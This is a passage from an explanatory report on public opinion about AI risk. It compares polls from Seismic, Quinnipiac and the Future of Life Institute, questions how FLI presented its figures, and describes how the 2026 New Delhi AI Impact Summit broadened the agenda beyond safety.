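| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Pairs of opposing statements | 69% chose prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The seemingly contradictory results in the first and last rows can both be true, for the same reason as the conflicting surveys of AI researchers. Seismic compared worries with one another, while Quinnipiac asked about one worry by itself. A person can be somewhat concerned about extinction but more concerned about jobs, children and surveillance.

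Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. Quinnipiac polled people in the month of Coxon's post, when extinction was in the news, and more than a year of campaigning and new models may separate its poll from the Seismic survey. Measuring how much of the gap comes from people changing their minds would require asking similar people the same question at both times. The 73 percent also combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned, and a politician would want to know which of them will vote based on the issue.

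McCoy can cite the Seismic result to argue that a danger people rank last has to be raised alongside others to get onto the agenda. Leicht can cite the Quinnipiac result as evidence of the broad but shallow support that he doesn't want a clumsy campaign to spoil. Seismic also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so a movement whose marchers are mostly men is missing its most receptive audience.

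The Future of Life Institute's polls need more caution because the institute was campaigning for the answers it got. When it launched the superintelligence statement, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently subtracted the 5 percent who supported fast, unregulated development from 100, counting everyone who was unsure as an opponent. A comment in *Statement on Superintelligence - FLI Open Letter* (2025), a forum thread, points out that the 64 percent includes people who want superhuman AI never to exist. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements. Few people will choose to release a dangerous machine before it is proved safe, and the choice doesn't reveal what they would give up to prevent its release. The rise from 64 to 69 percent is not a trend, because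 the two questions were different.

### Poorer countries and the New Delhi summit

Nearly all of these polls, marches and bills were American. Transformer cites a complaint from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that AI safety debate mainly serves institutions in rich countries. Transformer also names content moderators in Nairobi among the people with the least voice in the field. Some people in poorer countries endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration after a coalition had finished the text in New Orleans. They included a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government and more than a dozen staff and students of one university in southern Brazil.

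Resistance to AI also has followers outside the West. *Pause before you leap* (2026), an article in Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes a global movement against the industry's haste and identifies the expansion of data centres as the issue it protests most loudly. The article opens with Marion Meyers, an AI researcher who became uneasy because her training taught her to build things but included too little about their effects on society.

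In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. The summit's title no longer included the word "safety", as the first one's had, and its programme was much broader than Bletchley's. The Indian government organised the preparations around seven themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI. Others included skills, social inclusion and wider access to computing power.

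The choice of host therefore changed the agenda more than years of open letters from critics had. It did not simply replace the safety community's concerns with those of AI ethics, because a government that seeks more computing power wants more AI, while many critics of the industry want less. Including a country's ministers also does not mean that its data labellers are represented, since a minister who hopes to attract more labelling work from foreign companies has a reason to say little about what it pays.
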